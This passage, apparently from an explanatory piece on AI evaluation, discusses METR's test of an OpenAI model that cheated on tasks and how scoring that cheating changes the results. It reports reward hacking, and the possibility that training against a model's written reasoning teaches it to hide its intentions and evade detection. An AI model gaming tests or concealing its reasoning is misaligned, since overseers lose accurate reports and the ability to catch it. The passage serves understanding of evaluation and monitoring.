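The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in both. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It judged from other test results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, which suggests that the highest figure is misleading.

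These figures come from a test, so they do not show how the model came to cheat. METR thought that the wording of the tasks and prompts could also affect how often the model cheated. Still, the example shows that a criterion can fail even when specialists write it for tasks with checkable answers. People had time here to examine the attempts and correct the score, but Wiener feared they would not have that time with faster machines.

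METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. It approved of OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its written reasoning, because such training could lead a model to hide its intentions. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more concerned, since those models might have learned to evade detection. Undetected cheating counts as success in all three rows of the table.
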